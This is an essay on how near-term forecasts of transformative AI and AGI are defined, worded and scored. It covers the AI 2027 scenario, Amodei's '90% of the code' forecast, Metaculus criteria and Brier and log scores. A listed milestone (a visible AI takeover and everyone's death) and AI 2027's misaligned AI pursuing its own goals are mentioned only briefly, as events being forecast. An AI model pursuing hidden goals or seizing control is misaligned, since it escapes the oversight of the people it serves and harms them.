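# Scoring near-term forecasts of transformative AI, and what a missed date shows

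## What kinds of AI forecast are there, and what does it mean for one to fail?

Forecasts of advanced AI are claims about when machines will become far more capable than they are now, or have a far greater effect on the world. Researchers, company heads, professional forecasters and bloggers make them in different forms. Some name a year, some give odds or spread them over a century, and some write out a story month by month. A forecast that names a year can be plainly false, while one that gives odds can only be more or less well judged. So we need to know what kind of forecast it was, and what event it was about, before we can call it a failure.

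### What the dates are dates of

The widest term for that event is *transformative AI*. Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, written for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, defined it as AI that brings about a transition comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution, or a bigger one. That leaves a lot to judgement, so Karnofsky added a more detailed test, which any one of three developments would pass:

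- AI that could do all the work of human scientists, unaided, in developing a technology that goes on to drive such a transition.
- AI that could do the jobs making up most of the world's full-time employment in 2016, or over half of its wages, at roughly what people cost.
- A technology that is itself AI, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, advanced enough to drive the transition directly.

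*Artificial general intelligence* (AGI) is defined by its ability to match people across nearly all cognitive tasks. Forecasters word this definition differently, and the differences matter. *Superintelligence* greatly exceeds people in virtually every domain. Karnofsky meant transformative AI to be easier to reach than either. A system that reads the scientific literature, forms hypotheses and designs experiments might transform the economy while still being very bad at much of what people do.

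These concepts have no sharp boundaries. Toby Ord, in Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (2026), compares AGI to a cloud on a mountainside. Hikers can see it from the valley and later agree that they walked through it, but they can't name the step at which they entered. Ord thinks the mist has already started, since an article in *Nature* argued in February 2026 that existing systems count as AGI. A forecast date for AGI therefore gets harder to check as AGI gets closer.

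A *timeline* is a forecast of when a stated milestone will arrive, but people often leave the milestone unstated. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists some they may have in mind: a system with particular capabilities, an impact on the physical world, AI taking over AI research, the point past which human decisions can no longer change the outcome, a visible takeover by AI, and everyone's death. These could be years apart, yet even careful record-keepers mix them. *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (AI Futures Project, 2026) traces the AGI forecasts of the group's founder, Daniel Kokotajlo, back to 2018. Its entry for November 2020 is a forecast of the "point of no return", and its entry for November 2023 is about automating 99% of remote jobs.

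*Takeoff* is the period in which AI goes from automating its own research to far exceeding people, and the word also refers to how fast that happens. The idea behind a fast takeoff is a loop in which better AI speeds up AI research, which produces better AI. In the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, Lifland, a forecaster in Kokotajlo's group, described a version in which the loop runs from full automation of coding to superintelligence in about a year. Someone could correctly predict the month the loop starts and still be badly wrong about how long it lasts.

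### The forms a forecast takes

The simplest form is a bare date. In *The State of AI Report 2026*, Benaich (2026) made a set of predictions to grade a year later. One of them, listed in the State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027* (2026), is, in full, "AGI 2027." Taken as a claim that AGI arrives during 2027, this is true or false (if people can agree on what AGI is), and it is equally false whether AGI arrives in 2028 or 2060. It doesn't indicate how confident Benaich is.

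Other forecasts give a probability that something will happen by a certain date. Karnofsky put the chance of transformative AI within 20 years, by 2036, at 10% or more. That forecast won't be proved wrong if transformative AI hasn't arrived by 2036, or proved right if it arrives in 2030. No outcome can refute a single probability unless it was 0% or 100%. We can only score it, ideally alongside many others. It can still score badly. The writer Benjamin Todd gave AI a 7% chance of solving a famous open mathematics problem by December 2027, and AI appears to have done so in September 2026. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) calls that 7% "woefully off", which seems fair, though 7% did not rule out a solution.

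Some forecasters give a full distribution, with a probability for every year. In early 2026 Kokotajlo gave one for AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Forethought reports that it peaked in 2028, with a 27% chance of arrival by then, a median of 2030, and the middle 80% of the probability running from 2027 to some time after 2050. A distribution does badly when the event happens at a time to which the forecaster gave little probability. This can happen because the whole curve is too early or too late, or because it is too narrow. Ord's distribution, for a somewhat different milestone, is wider, with an 80% range from 3 to 100 years. Few outcomes would count strongly against so wide a forecast, but if AI does arrive in 2030, someone who had concentrated their probability around that year deserves more credit than Ord.

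A scenario is a story with dates in it. The best known is *AI 2027*, which Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues published in April 2025. It runs from that year's AI agents to superintelligence. Asking whether such a story is true as a whole makes no sense, because ten independent claims at 80% each have only about an 11% chance of all coming true, and a detailed scenario contains far more than ten. Lifland said on the AXRP podcast that the particular goals the story gives its misaligned AI had perhaps a 10% or 20% chance of being right, because any specific answer was unlikely.

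Writing down the most likely event at each step doesn't help much. If every month has a 3% chance of something wild, as Lifland supposed, a writer who picks the most likely option each month will describe three years in which nothing wild happens, even though the chance of at least one wild event in those 36 months is about two in three.

Readers can usefully ask whether events are following roughly the path a scenario describes, and how fast. Events may move faster than the scenario, or more slowly. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated that real progress was at about 65% of the scenario's pace, a figure they later raised to about 75%. If events take a different path altogether, changing the scenario's dates won't make it accurate.

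A conditional forecast applies only if a stated condition is met. The dates in the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) from Kokotajlo's group assume that AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible, with no government stepping in to slow it down. (Before that update, the group's supporting documents implied an allowance for such slowdowns, while some members assumed there would be none.) If the condition fails, the forecast can't be scored as right or wrong. That could happen. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) give dates that assume no substantial deliberate slowdown, but they also call for a pause in frontier AI development, which would make those dates impossible to check.

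The last kind of forecast is the vague remark. Kanchwala (2026) reported in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* that Hassabis, the founder of Google DeepMind, expects AGI, meaning human-level cognition across a broad range of abilities, in two to three years. People can check that range, at least roughly, by late 2029. But the "It's soon" in the headline can neither fail nor succeed, because there is no date on which "soon" becomes false.

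### Mode, median and mean

A distribution holds more than most people want to hear, and so forecasters boil it down to one year. There are several ways to do this, and they can give very different answers. Take an invented forecast, made at the start of 2027, for some AI milestone:

| Year | Chance of arrival in that year | Chance of arrival by the end of it |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 10% | 10% |
| 2028 | 20% | 30% |
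| 2029 | 15% | 45% |
| 2030 | 10% | 55% |
| 2031 | 8% | 63% |
| 2032 | 7% | 70% |
| 2033–2042 | 20% (2% a year) | 90% |
| 2043–2062 | 10% (0.5% a year) | 100% |

This distribution is *right-skewed*, meaning it rises quickly to a peak and then falls slowly over a long tail of later years. Timelines often have this shape because a future milestone cannot arrive before today but can always take longer.

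The *mode* is the single most likely year, here 2028. The *median* is the year by which the event is as likely as not to have happened, here 2030, when the running total passes 50%. The *mean* is the average of all the years, each weighted by its probability, and comes to about 2033 if we use the midpoint of each long span. A forecaster could therefore honestly answer "when?" with 2028, 2030 or 2033 based on the same beliefs.

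Suppose 2028, the forecaster's modal year, ends without transformative AI. The forecaster gave only a 30% chance of arrival by then, and so a 70% chance of this outcome. They gave arrival in 2028 itself only a 20% chance, which shows that a mode can be the best single guess even when the forecaster expects it to be wrong.

The mean has a different weakness, because it is sensitive to the far tail. If the last 10% of the probability in the table moves a hundred years later, the mean jumps from 2033 to 2043, while the mode and the median don't change. If "never" gets any probability, there is no finite mean.

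A forecaster can get a single date from a computer model of AI progress in two ways. One is to set each of the model's many uncertain inputs to its middle value and run the model once. The other is to run the model many times with inputs drawn at random and take the middle result. Only the second date is the median of the model's forecast, though the first is easily mistaken for it. AI Futures Project warns that the two sometimes differ significantly.

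### The year in a title

When work on *AI 2027* began, 2027 was Kokotajlo's median. By the time the scenario came out, in April 2025, his median had moved to 2028. Scott Alexander, a co-author, explained in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that the scenario kept its 2027 date because that was still Kokotajlo's modal year and because changing it would have been annoying. The other authors' medians fell later in the 2020s or in the early 2030s, with Lifland's for AGI at 2031. Alexander suggested reading the scenario as something like an 80th-percentile fast outcome, meaning there was about a one-in-five chance of events moving at least that quickly.

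Few people could have known this from the title. In January 2026, after Kokotajlo's median had moved to December 2030, several newspapers reported that the forecast had slipped. AI Futures Project objected that the newspapers were comparing the old mode with new medians, or with the output of a new model run on median inputs. Those inputs were Lifland's, though some of the papers presented them as Kokotajlo's view. Comparing the old mode, the middle of 2027, with December 2030 gives a slip of about three and a half years. Comparing the medians gives about two and a half, if "2028" is taken as the middle of that year, so about a year of the reported slip came from switching statistics.

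The newspapers were wrong, but the group had made the mistake easy, and it conceded that it had not reported its mode or its old medians very prominently. Putting a modal year on the cover invites readers to treat it as a deadline. Ord observes in Forethought that academics may hope people will hear a named year as a median, but most people hear it as the moment from which they are allowed to complain. If 2027 ends with no intelligence explosion, the bare date will have been wrong, but the outcome will be the one that each author, in April 2025, thought more likely than not.

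### Too early and too late

A forecast can also fail because the event happens long before the predicted date, and recently this has been the more common mistake. Todd reviewed 18 months of AI forecasts and found that nearly everyone had expected slower progress than occurred. The main exception was the heads of AI companies, who were a little too optimistic. Todd's own forecast for FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, was 32% by the end of 2026, but models had reached 94% by September. The most striking miss came from a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 published AI researchers, whose median date for AI solving an unsolved problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems was about 2054. By Todd's account, AI seems to have solved one of the Millennium problems in September 2026, about 28 years early, and by October it had solved hundreds of other important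 open problems.

We can tell that a forecast date was too early once it passes without the event, but we can't tell that a date was too late until the event happens. This skews any casual tally of failed forecasts, because until a milestone is reached, every date for it that has passed was too early. A list of expired AGI predictions will therefore show only over-optimism, regardless of how the outstanding forecasts turn out.

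The same forecasters can err in both directions within a year. Kokotajlo's group pushed its dates back during 2025. In November 2026, the evaluator METR estimated how much faster Anthropic was making progress, and the group worked out that AI was speeding up progress there by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even the group's most aggressive model-based forecast had put the chance of a speedup that large by November at under 4%. Lifland and colleagues now think 2027 will likely bring a superhuman AI researcher, meaning AI that a company would choose over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. Their estimates of the chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually everything before 2028 range from 35% to 65%. Mowshowitz agrees with the direction of the change but puts the chance of a superhuman researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, and worries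 that some people have begun to treat superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline rather than a possibility.

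## When is an AI forecast worded clearly enough to be judged?

We can judge a forecast only if we know which outcomes would count against it. Many AI forecasts fail this test because of a single word, such as "may", or an ambiguous phrase, such as "the code". Intelligence analysts had the same problem in the 1950s, and their lessons apply to AI forecasts with little change.

### The odds behind the words

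In March 1951 the CIA's Office of National Estimates warned that an attack on Yugoslavia that year was "a serious possibility". In *Words of Estimative Probability*, Sherman Kent recalls a State Department official asking what odds that meant. Kent, who sat on the board that produced the estimate, said about 65%, which startled the official, whose staff had read the phrase as much lower odds. Kent then asked the other board members, who had all agreed to the wording, what odds they had in mind, and their figures ran from about 20% to 80%.

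Kent and a colleague drew up a table that matched five phrases to ranges of odds. They reserved "possible" for events that were neither certain nor ruled out and whose odds the analyst could not estimate, and they treated "may", "might" and "could" as synonyms for it. Some other colleagues, whom Kent called the poets, thought the table gave language a bogus precision, and Kent gave up on getting everyone to use it.

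*The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, a survey by Wark published alongside Kent's essay, shows how far readers shared these meanings. Wark collected answers from 240 intelligence analysts and 63 policy officers. The analysts put a percentage on each of 41 expressions. Wark counted an expression's meaning as agreed if at least 70% of people answered within 10 percentage points of the most common answer.

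| Expression | Kent's meaning | Analysts' most common answer | Analysts within 10 points of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost certainly | 93%, give or take 6 | 90% | 99% |
| Probably | 75%, give or take 12 | 75% | 90% |
| Probably not | 30%, give or take 10 | 20% | 85% |
| We believe | same as "probably" | 70% | 55% |
| May | no odds | 50% | 73% |
| Could | no odds | 50% | 60% |
| Possibly | no odds | 50% | 53% |

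"Probably" works quite well. "May" only just passes Wark's test, while "could" and "possibly" fail it. A figure of 50% is also hard to interpret, because when someone marked a range of odds, Wark recorded the midpoint. Wark therefore recorded 50% for a person who thought "possibly" covered everything from 10% to 90%, so the figure could mean either "as likely as not" or "no idea".

Vague dates were no clearer than vague odds. Analysts disagreed on whether "the next few years" meant two to three years, two to four or two to five. The policy officers they wrote for also tended to take the same words to mean lower odds than the analysts did.

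### What "may" and "could" do to a prediction

"AGI may arrive in 2027" doesn't rule anything out. The author can claim to have been right if AGI arrives and point to the word "may" if it doesn't. We also can't score the forecast as a probability, because it doesn't give one. We could use the 50% from Wark's survey, but the author might have meant 5%.

Another problem with "could" is that, as Kent noted, it had also long been used to describe a capability, as in a sentence about a radar that the Soviets could develop. "AI could do half of all office work by 2028" might be about what AI systems will be able to do or about what employers will actually have them do, and the two may be years apart.

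These words appear even in high-stakes documents. On 2 November 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, amended the filing for its stock-market listing. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, quotes a new passage in which the company says it "may imminently meet" its own safety policy's definition of dramatically accelerated progress due to AI. However exact that definition is, the sentence gives no odds and no date. That's reasonable in a list of risks for investors, where the passage appears, but it means the sentence can't turn out to be wrong if someone quotes it as a forecast.

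### AI and 90% of the code

On 10 March 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made one of the best-known short-range forecasts about AI. According to the transcript of the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* (2025), he described a world "where AI is writing 90 percent of the code" and said, "I think we'll be there in three to six months". He added that in twelve months "we may be in a world" where AI writes essentially all of it.

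Only one of these two forecasts can be proved wrong. The 90% forecast has a threshold and a window, which ran from 10 June to 10 September 2025. Its "we think" also gives rough odds, since Kent hoped readers would take that phrase to mean about 75%. The twelve-month forecast uses "may", so no outcome in March 2026 could refute it.

Press coverage blurred the difference. Fortune (2025) quoted the twelve-month forecast correctly but ran a photo caption that left out the "may". Fortune also said the predicted change could eliminate thousands of jobs. In the answer that included the forecast, Amodei had said that programmers would still have to specify what they wanted and make the design decisions. He said AI would make them more productive for as long as this lasted, though he didn't expect it to last.

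The bigger difficulty is "the code". Amodei didn't say whether he meant the whole world's code, that of large software companies or Anthropic's own. He also didn't say whether to count lines or contributions, which are packages of changes that a programmer submits and may contain one line or thousands. And "writing" could cover everything an AI drafts or only what people accept and merge into the product. Together, these options make twelve different forecasts.

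The forecast failed on its broadest reading. Keenable's *AI predictions that missed their deadlines* (2026), a secondary compilation, reports later public estimates of around 25% to 30% at major companies. It warns that such figures vary with the organisation and the measure, but different ways of counting are unlikely to explain the gap between 30% and 90%.

Anthropic's own code is the most favourable case. Ghosh (2026), in *80% Code Used In Claude Is Written By Claude, Claims Anthopic*, reported in June 2026 that Claude was writing more than 80% of the new production code merged at the company. Anthropic's stock-market filing has a later figure, over 90% of the company's code contributions in September 2026, as Europa Press' *Claude ya escribe el 90 % del código de Anthropic* (2026) reports. This figure seems to have been in the original version of the filing, Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration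 Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October, because LeMagIT's *90 % du code de Claude est désormais écrit par Claude* (2026) had it in a headline the next day.

So Anthropic had reached 90% by September 2026, a year after Amodei's window closed. Neither figure is for September 2025, so we have to infer whether it had reached 90% by the deadline. If it used the same measure throughout, it probably had not, because it announced "more than 80%" nine months later.

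| Reading of "the code" | Figure | Source | True by 10 September 2025? |
|---|---|---|---|
| All code, or all code at large companies | 25–30% | Keenable | No |
| Code merged at Anthropic | over 80%, June 2026 | Ghosh | Probably not |
| Contributions at Anthropic | over 90%, September 2026 | Europa Press | Unclear, but true a year later |
| Everything AI drafts, kept or not | none | none | Can't be scored |

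AI's share of the code can differ depending on whether we count lines or contributions. According to the filing, Anthropic added more than 45 times as much code per engineer per day in the third quarter of 2026 as it did on average in 2024. Suppose engineers still write as much by hand as they did in 2024. Their share of the volume is then at most 1/45, or about 2%, and AI's share is about 98%, even though its share of contributions might be only a little over 90%. AI can also write 90% of the code without replacing any human work, by adding nine lines for every line that people were already writing. People who took a forecast to be about programmers' jobs could therefore reach the opposite verdict from people who took it to be about volume, even if they looked at the same company.

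It seems fairest to grade the reading a careful listener would have taken away at the time, rather than the one that is easiest to defend afterwards. Amodei was answering a question about jobs across the economy and said "the code" without mentioning Anthropic. He had just said "what we are finding", which might hint at the company's own experience, but few listeners would have noticed that. The forecast was therefore a miss, though a much less embarrassing one than it looked in September 2025, because at least one large developer reached the forecast level within about a year.

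Amodei later told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that progress in AI had been roughly what he expected, "plus or minus a year or two". He was referring to the general trend, not the code forecast. That margin is sensible for a prediction made a decade ahead, but for one made three to six months ahead it would be several times longer than the forecast period.

### Anthropic's forecast of "powerful AI"

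Four days before that talk, Anthropic (2025) sent the US government its recommendations for a national AI plan, in which it anticipated that powerful AI systems "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027". In its post about the submission, Anthropic worded the forecast much more strongly: "we expect powerful AI systems will emerge in late 2026 or early 2027".

The forecast in the submission can't turn out false, because "could" and "as soon as" only give an early date that the company considered possible. Anthropic committed to more in the post, which uses "expect", a word that analysts in Wark's survey most often put at 80%, and gives a window that closes in early 2027. At the Council on Foreign Relations, Amodei said with 70% or 80% confidence that AI as intelligent as Nobel Prize winners was two, three or "maybe four years" away, which extends the window to March 2029. People who disagree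 about whether "Anthropic's prediction" came true may well be judging different predictions.

The version in the post is the one worth scoring, but as of December 2026 the period it covers has not ended. Both documents list the same four properties that powerful AI will have, so we can at least check which of them AI already has.

Anthropic's forecast includes intellectual ability at least equal to a Nobel Prize winner's in "most disciplines", and gives biology, computer science, mathematics and engineering as examples. AI seems to have met this standard in mathematics, since by Todd's account it had solved hundreds of important open problems by October 2026. But judging "most disciplines" requires a list of disciplines and a test for each, and Anthropic supplied neither. Mathematics, computer science and engineering have no Nobel Prize. Biology has one, but it usually rewards a discovery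 that took years of experiments to establish, so a system could have the ability by early 2027 without having produced such a discovery yet.

Powerful AI must also be able to use all the interfaces available to a person doing digital work, including text, audio, video, mouse, keyboard and the internet. Some commercial models could already browse the web and control a mouse when Anthropic wrote this. By December 2026, AI systems cover everything on the list, though not always in one system. Under a strict reading of "all", one obscure program that the AI can't use would mean the property isn't met, but nobody is going to test every program. A reasonable judge would probably call this property met, or nearly so.

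The forecast also includes the ability to work through complex tasks autonomously for "hours, days, or even weeks", much as a very capable employee would. Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* (2026) gives the company's own estimate that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development. That is good evidence for hours of independent work but weaker evidence for weeks. The wording also specifies how long the system works but not how much it gets done, so a slow system could qualify by spending a week on something that takes a person an afternoon. Measures of time horizon avoid this problem by timing skilled people on the same tasks.

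The last property is the ability to interface with the physical world by controlling laboratory equipment, robots and manufacturing tools through digital connections. Any model that can send commands to a networked instrument has this ability in a minimal sense. Running a laboratory as well as its staff do would be far harder, and Anthropic didn't say which it meant.

A lenient judge could therefore say that powerful AI already exists, while a strict one might not agree for years. Anthropic also suggested picturing powerful AI as "a country of geniuses in a datacenter", and many people will probably judge the forecast by that image rather than by the list. By that standard, the forecast hasn't come true yet. Anthropic estimates that even in its own work, about three-quarters of the AI research is not led by Claude.

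### Criteria written in advance

Forecasting platforms try to prevent such arguments by publishing resolution criteria before anyone makes a forecast. Metaculus, a website where large numbers of people forecast the same questions, has two long-running questions about AGI. The easier one asks when a single "weakly general" system will be able to do all of the following:

- pass a text-only Turing test, in which judges try to tell the machine from a person, of the type used for the Loebner Prize, a former chatbot contest
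- score at least 90% on Winograd schemas, which are sentences with a pronoun that only common sense can interpret
- reach the 75th percentile on the mathematics section of the SAT, a US college entrance exam, with fewer than ten SAT exams in its training data
- learn the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* and explore all 24 of its rooms in under 100 hours of play

The harder question requires a two-hour Turing test with images and audio, high scores on tests of academic knowledge and programming, and a robot that can assemble a complicated model car from its instructions. These criteria leave much less to argue about than the word "AGI" does, because they replace it with tasks that the authors hoped would go together with AGI.

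Another approach is to let a person decide whether the forecast came true. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 experts and superforecasters (people with an outstanding record in forecasting contests) for a tournament on threats to humanity. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* describes one question, which was whether Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who wrote *Superintelligence*, would affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. Superforecasters put the probability at 1% and experts in the field at 9%.

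A named judge can take in evidence that no one foresaw when writing the question, which a fixed list of tests can't do. But the question is now partly about Bostrom. Bostrom might have very high standards, refuse to comment, or die before 2030. If we ignore the chance of Bostrom affirming AGI by mistake, the probability is a product:

P(Bostrom affirms AGI) = P(AGI exists) × P(Bostrom affirms it, if it exists)

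An expert's answer of 9% doesn't show how likely they thought AGI was by 2030. They might have given AGI a 15% chance of existing by then and Bostrom a 60% chance of affirming it in time (0.15 × 0.6 = 0.09), or they might have given AGI only a 9% chance and been certain that Bostrom would affirm it. The choice of judge alone can also determine how the question resolves. If the question had named the people who argued in *Nature* in February 2026 that existing systems count as AGI, it would already have resolved yes.

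### How careful criteria go wrong

Sometimes a system meets a forecast's criteria but lacks the ability the forecast was meant to track. An AI could chat convincingly, pass a school exam and finish an old video game, and so resolve the easier Metaculus question as yes, while being unable to hold down any job. Developers can make this more likely by training their systems on the kind of task in the test, which raises scores faster than general ability. Forecasts about code have the same problem. A forecaster who used "90% of contributions" as a stand-in for "companies no longer need programmers" would have seen Anthropic reach that figure while its engineers were still working.

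A question can also stay open while AI transforms the world. If AI takes over nearly all scientific research in 2029 but robot hands still can't assemble the model car, the harder Metaculus question will remain open. A question can also stay open for mundane reasons, such as nobody running the video-game trial under the right conditions, or every leading model having read more than ten SAT exams on the internet. Forecasters who expect such problems will give a later date for the question than for AGI itself, so quoting their median as "the date of AGI" misreports what they think.

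A measure can also stop being useful before the forecast's date arrives. Once the leading models score close to 100% on a benchmark, it has *saturated*, and its scores no longer show further progress. A forecast that some model will pass 90% is unaffected, but a forecast about how far ahead the best model will be becomes useless, because the leading models' scores are all close together.

The measure may also disappear. PitchBook (2026) notes that OpenAI no longer reports scores on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software problems, so a forecast of the score OpenAI would report at the end of 2026 can no longer be judged. The end of the Loebner Prize is less of a problem for the easier Metaculus question, because that question requires the same *type* of test, not a win in the contest.

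### Rewriting a vague forecast

Take the claim "AI will soon be writing essentially all of the code." Here is one way to make it scorable, with invented odds:

> There is a 60% chance that, in the last three months of 2027, AI will write at least 95% of the new lines of code merged into production at three or more of these five companies: Alphabet, Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI. A line counts if an AI produced it and no person rewrote it before the merge. The companies' figures must appear in their securities filings or official publications by 30 June 2028. If a company reports only AI's share of contributions, that share counts instead. If fewer than three companies report either figure, the judge will use the largest published survey of engineers at the five companies, with the same 95% threshold for the group as a whole. If there is no such survey, the forecast is void. The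 judge is a software researcher, named here, who has no financial interest in any of the companies and whose decision is final.

The 95% threshold replaces "essentially all", and the list of companies replaces "the code". The publication deadline is six months after the end of the period being judged because companies take time to report. The forecast needs to name a judge, since otherwise the forecaster will end up judging it.

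The fallback rule takes the most thought. Companies have more reason to publish a high figure than a low one, so if the forecast became void whenever they published nothing, it would mostly be scored when it was going to succeed. Counting silence as failure would be unfair to the forecaster, because a company might reach 99% and never mention it. A survey is less precise than a company's own records, but it doesn't depend on what companies choose to publish.

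The forecast still needs a statement of what would change its author's mind before the deadline, such as "If no company on the list except Anthropic has reported a share above 75% by the end of June 2027, I will lower my odds to 20% and stop treating Anthropic as a guide to what other companies will do a year later. If two others have passed 90% by then, I will raise my odds to 85%."

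## How are probabilities and predicted dates scored?

The simplest way to score a forecaster is to count the predictions that came true. The annual State of AI Report does this publicly, and has graded 69 of its year-ahead predictions from the 2018 to 2025 editions as 33 hits, 13 partials and 23 misses. That is a hit rate of 48%, or 57% if a partial counts as half a hit.

### What a hit rate leaves out

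How much foresight a 48% hit rate shows depends on how likely the events were. If each of the 69 events had a 10% chance, we would expect about seven hits, so 33 would show remarkable foresight. But 33 hits would show no foresight if each event had a 50% chance, because we would then expect 34 or 35.

The State of AI Report team argues that most of its predictions were about unlikely events, and that it could have scored well by predicting that nothing unusual would happen. That seems fair for many of them. In 2021, it predicted that ASML, which makes chipmaking machines, would reach a market value of $500 billion, and a year later the company was worth about $165 billion. But at least four of the 33 predictions it scored as correct were that little would change. The team predicted that NVIDIA would not complete its purchase of the chip designer Arm, that NVIDIA's challengers would not weaken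 its position, that self-driving cars would remain largely at the research stage, and that global AI governance would not get far beyond voluntary commitments.

The team also grades its own predictions, sometimes generously. It predicted that a much smaller model would match the best accuracy on an image-recognition benchmark, and counted this as a hit when one "almost matched" it, with 89.53% against 90.88%. It gave itself a partial for predicting an investigation into a generative AI company over the 2024 US election, commenting "Not yet, but there's still time." Its policy is never to edit a prediction after publication, but according to a note beside one of the hits, the 2024 edition broadened the wording to "acquires or builds". The team does publish all of this, so anyone can regrade the list. Counting every partial as a hit would raise the hit rate to 67%.

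More basically, the predictions came without probabilities. A 48% hit rate is about what the team should have expected if it was 50% confident in each prediction, but it means the team was badly overconfident if it was 90% confident. Even when forecasters give probabilities, a hit rate can't distinguish these cases, because correctly favouring an outcome earns the same credit at 51% as at 99%.

### The Brier and logarithmic scores

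Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, proposed a score that uses the probability itself. Brier, who worked at the US Weather Bureau, was worried about forecasters "playing the system". He noted that it is often easier to work out which forecast will score well than what the weather will do.

The *Brier score* for a yes-or-no question is the squared gap between the forecast and the outcome:

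Brier score = (p − o)²

The Brier score is (p − o)², where p is the stated probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A score of 0 is perfect, 1 is the worst possible, and a forecast of 50% always scores 0.25. Brier's original version added the squared gaps for both outcomes, such as "rain" and "no rain", so it ran from 0 to 2. If we count partly correct predictions as misses, the State of AI Report's 69 predictions would have averaged 0.25 if each had been made with 50% confidence, and 0.43 with 90%.

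The *logarithmic score*, or log score, is the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened:

Log score = ln(probability given to the actual outcome)

It is 0 for a forecaster who was certain and right, and negative for everyone else, so higher is better.

Both are *proper scoring rules*, meaning that forecasters get the best expected score by reporting what they really believe. To see why, suppose a forecaster believes that an event has probability q but reports p. The Brier score they expect is:

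q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The forecaster can't change q(1 − q), which comes from the uncertainty of the event. The term (p − q)² is the penalty for misreporting, and it is zero only when p = q. The expected log score is q ln(p) + (1 − q) ln(1 − p). Its slope with respect to p is q/p − (1 − q)/(1 − p), which is zero only at p = q, so the forecaster again does best by reporting q.

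Scores that look as sensible can fail this test. Suppose the penalty were the plain gap between forecast and outcome, without squaring. Someone who believed an event was 70% likely would expect a penalty of 0.42 for saying so (0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7) but only 0.30 for saying 100%. The best strategy would be to round every forecast to 0% or 100%, whichever was closer. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, found the same kind of failure with real weather data. They compared forecasts of air pressure that differed only in how much uncertainty they expressed. Two intuitive but improper scores favoured forecasts with almost no uncertainty, even though the original forecasts were already overconfident.

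The Brier and log scores differ most when something happens that a forecaster considered very unlikely:

| Probability given to an event that then happened | Brier score (lower is better) | Log score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | −0.69 |
| 7% | 0.86 | −2.66 |
| 1% | 0.98 | −4.61 |
| 0.1% | 0.998 | −6.91 |
| 0% | 1 | minus infinity |

The 7% row is Todd's forecast for AI solving a famous open mathematics problem. Someone who had said 0.1% would have done only a little worse than Todd by the Brier score, but much worse by the log score. The larger gap seems right, since Todd gave the event 70 times as much probability.

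Metaculus uses log scores because it wants to forecast rare events with large consequences. But with log scores, one confident mistake can outweigh a long record of good forecasts. According to Metaculus' *Scores FAQ*, a forecaster who gives 0% to something that happens scores minus infinity, and no number of later successes can raise that average.

### Calibration and discrimination

An average Brier score doesn't indicate what a forecaster is doing wrong. In 1973 the meteorologist Murphy showed how to split it into three parts. Take an invented forecaster who answered ten yes-or-no questions about AI progress in 2026, using only two probabilities:

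| Forecast | Questions | Happened | Share that happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 5 | 4 | 80% |
| 20% | 5 | 2 | 40% |
| All | 10 | 6 | 60% |

The average Brier score is 0.225. Murphy's formula is:

Brier score = miscalibration − discrimination + uncertainty

*Miscalibration* is the average squared gap between each forecast probability and how often events given that probability happened. Here the gaps are 0.1 and 0.2, each for half the forecasts, so miscalibration is ½ × 0.01 + ½ × 0.04 = 0.025. Both gaps are in the same direction because this forecaster expected slower progress than occurred.

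*Discrimination* is the average squared gap between each group's share and the overall share. The groups came out at 80% and 40%, each 20 points from the overall 60%, so it is 0.04. It enters with a minus sign because separating likelier events from less likely ones improves the score. (Murphy called this term "resolution". The clearer name comes from *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers* (2020), a paper on the modern form of the method.)

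*Uncertainty* depends only on how often the events happen, and is highest when half of them do. Here it is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. The three terms combine to give 0.025 − 0.04 + 0.24 = 0.225.

Siegert's *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition* gives a more intuitive way to get the same numbers. Someone who had said 60% every time would have scored 0.24, which is the uncertainty term. If our forecaster had said 80% and 40% instead of 70% and 20%, they would have scored 0.20. They therefore gained 0.04 (0.24 − 0.20) by telling the questions apart and lost 0.025 (0.225 − 0.20) by giving them the wrong probabilities.

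The person who said 60% every time was perfectly calibrated but still did worse than our forecaster. This matters for AI forecasts because people often cite good calibration as if it were enough to decide who to listen to. A forecaster can be well calibrated about AI with no idea which developments will come first.

But ten questions are far too few to draw conclusions from. If our forecaster's 20% forecasts were exactly right and the five events were independent, two or more would still happen about 26% of the time, so the apparent bias towards slow progress could easily be luck. Small samples also make the 0.20 look more attainable than it is. *Estimating reliability and resolution of probability forecasts* shows that the decomposition overestimates how well a forecaster could do after recalibration, because it fits the corrections to the same outcomes it scores them on.

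### Ranges that are too narrow

Many AI forecasts are about quantities, such as a benchmark score or a company's value, and people often give these as a range. Nicholas Carlini (2024), in *You should forecast the future of AI*, asked readers about 30 questions on AI in 2027 and 2030. Readers answered half of them with a probability and the rest with a range they were 90% sure would contain the answer.

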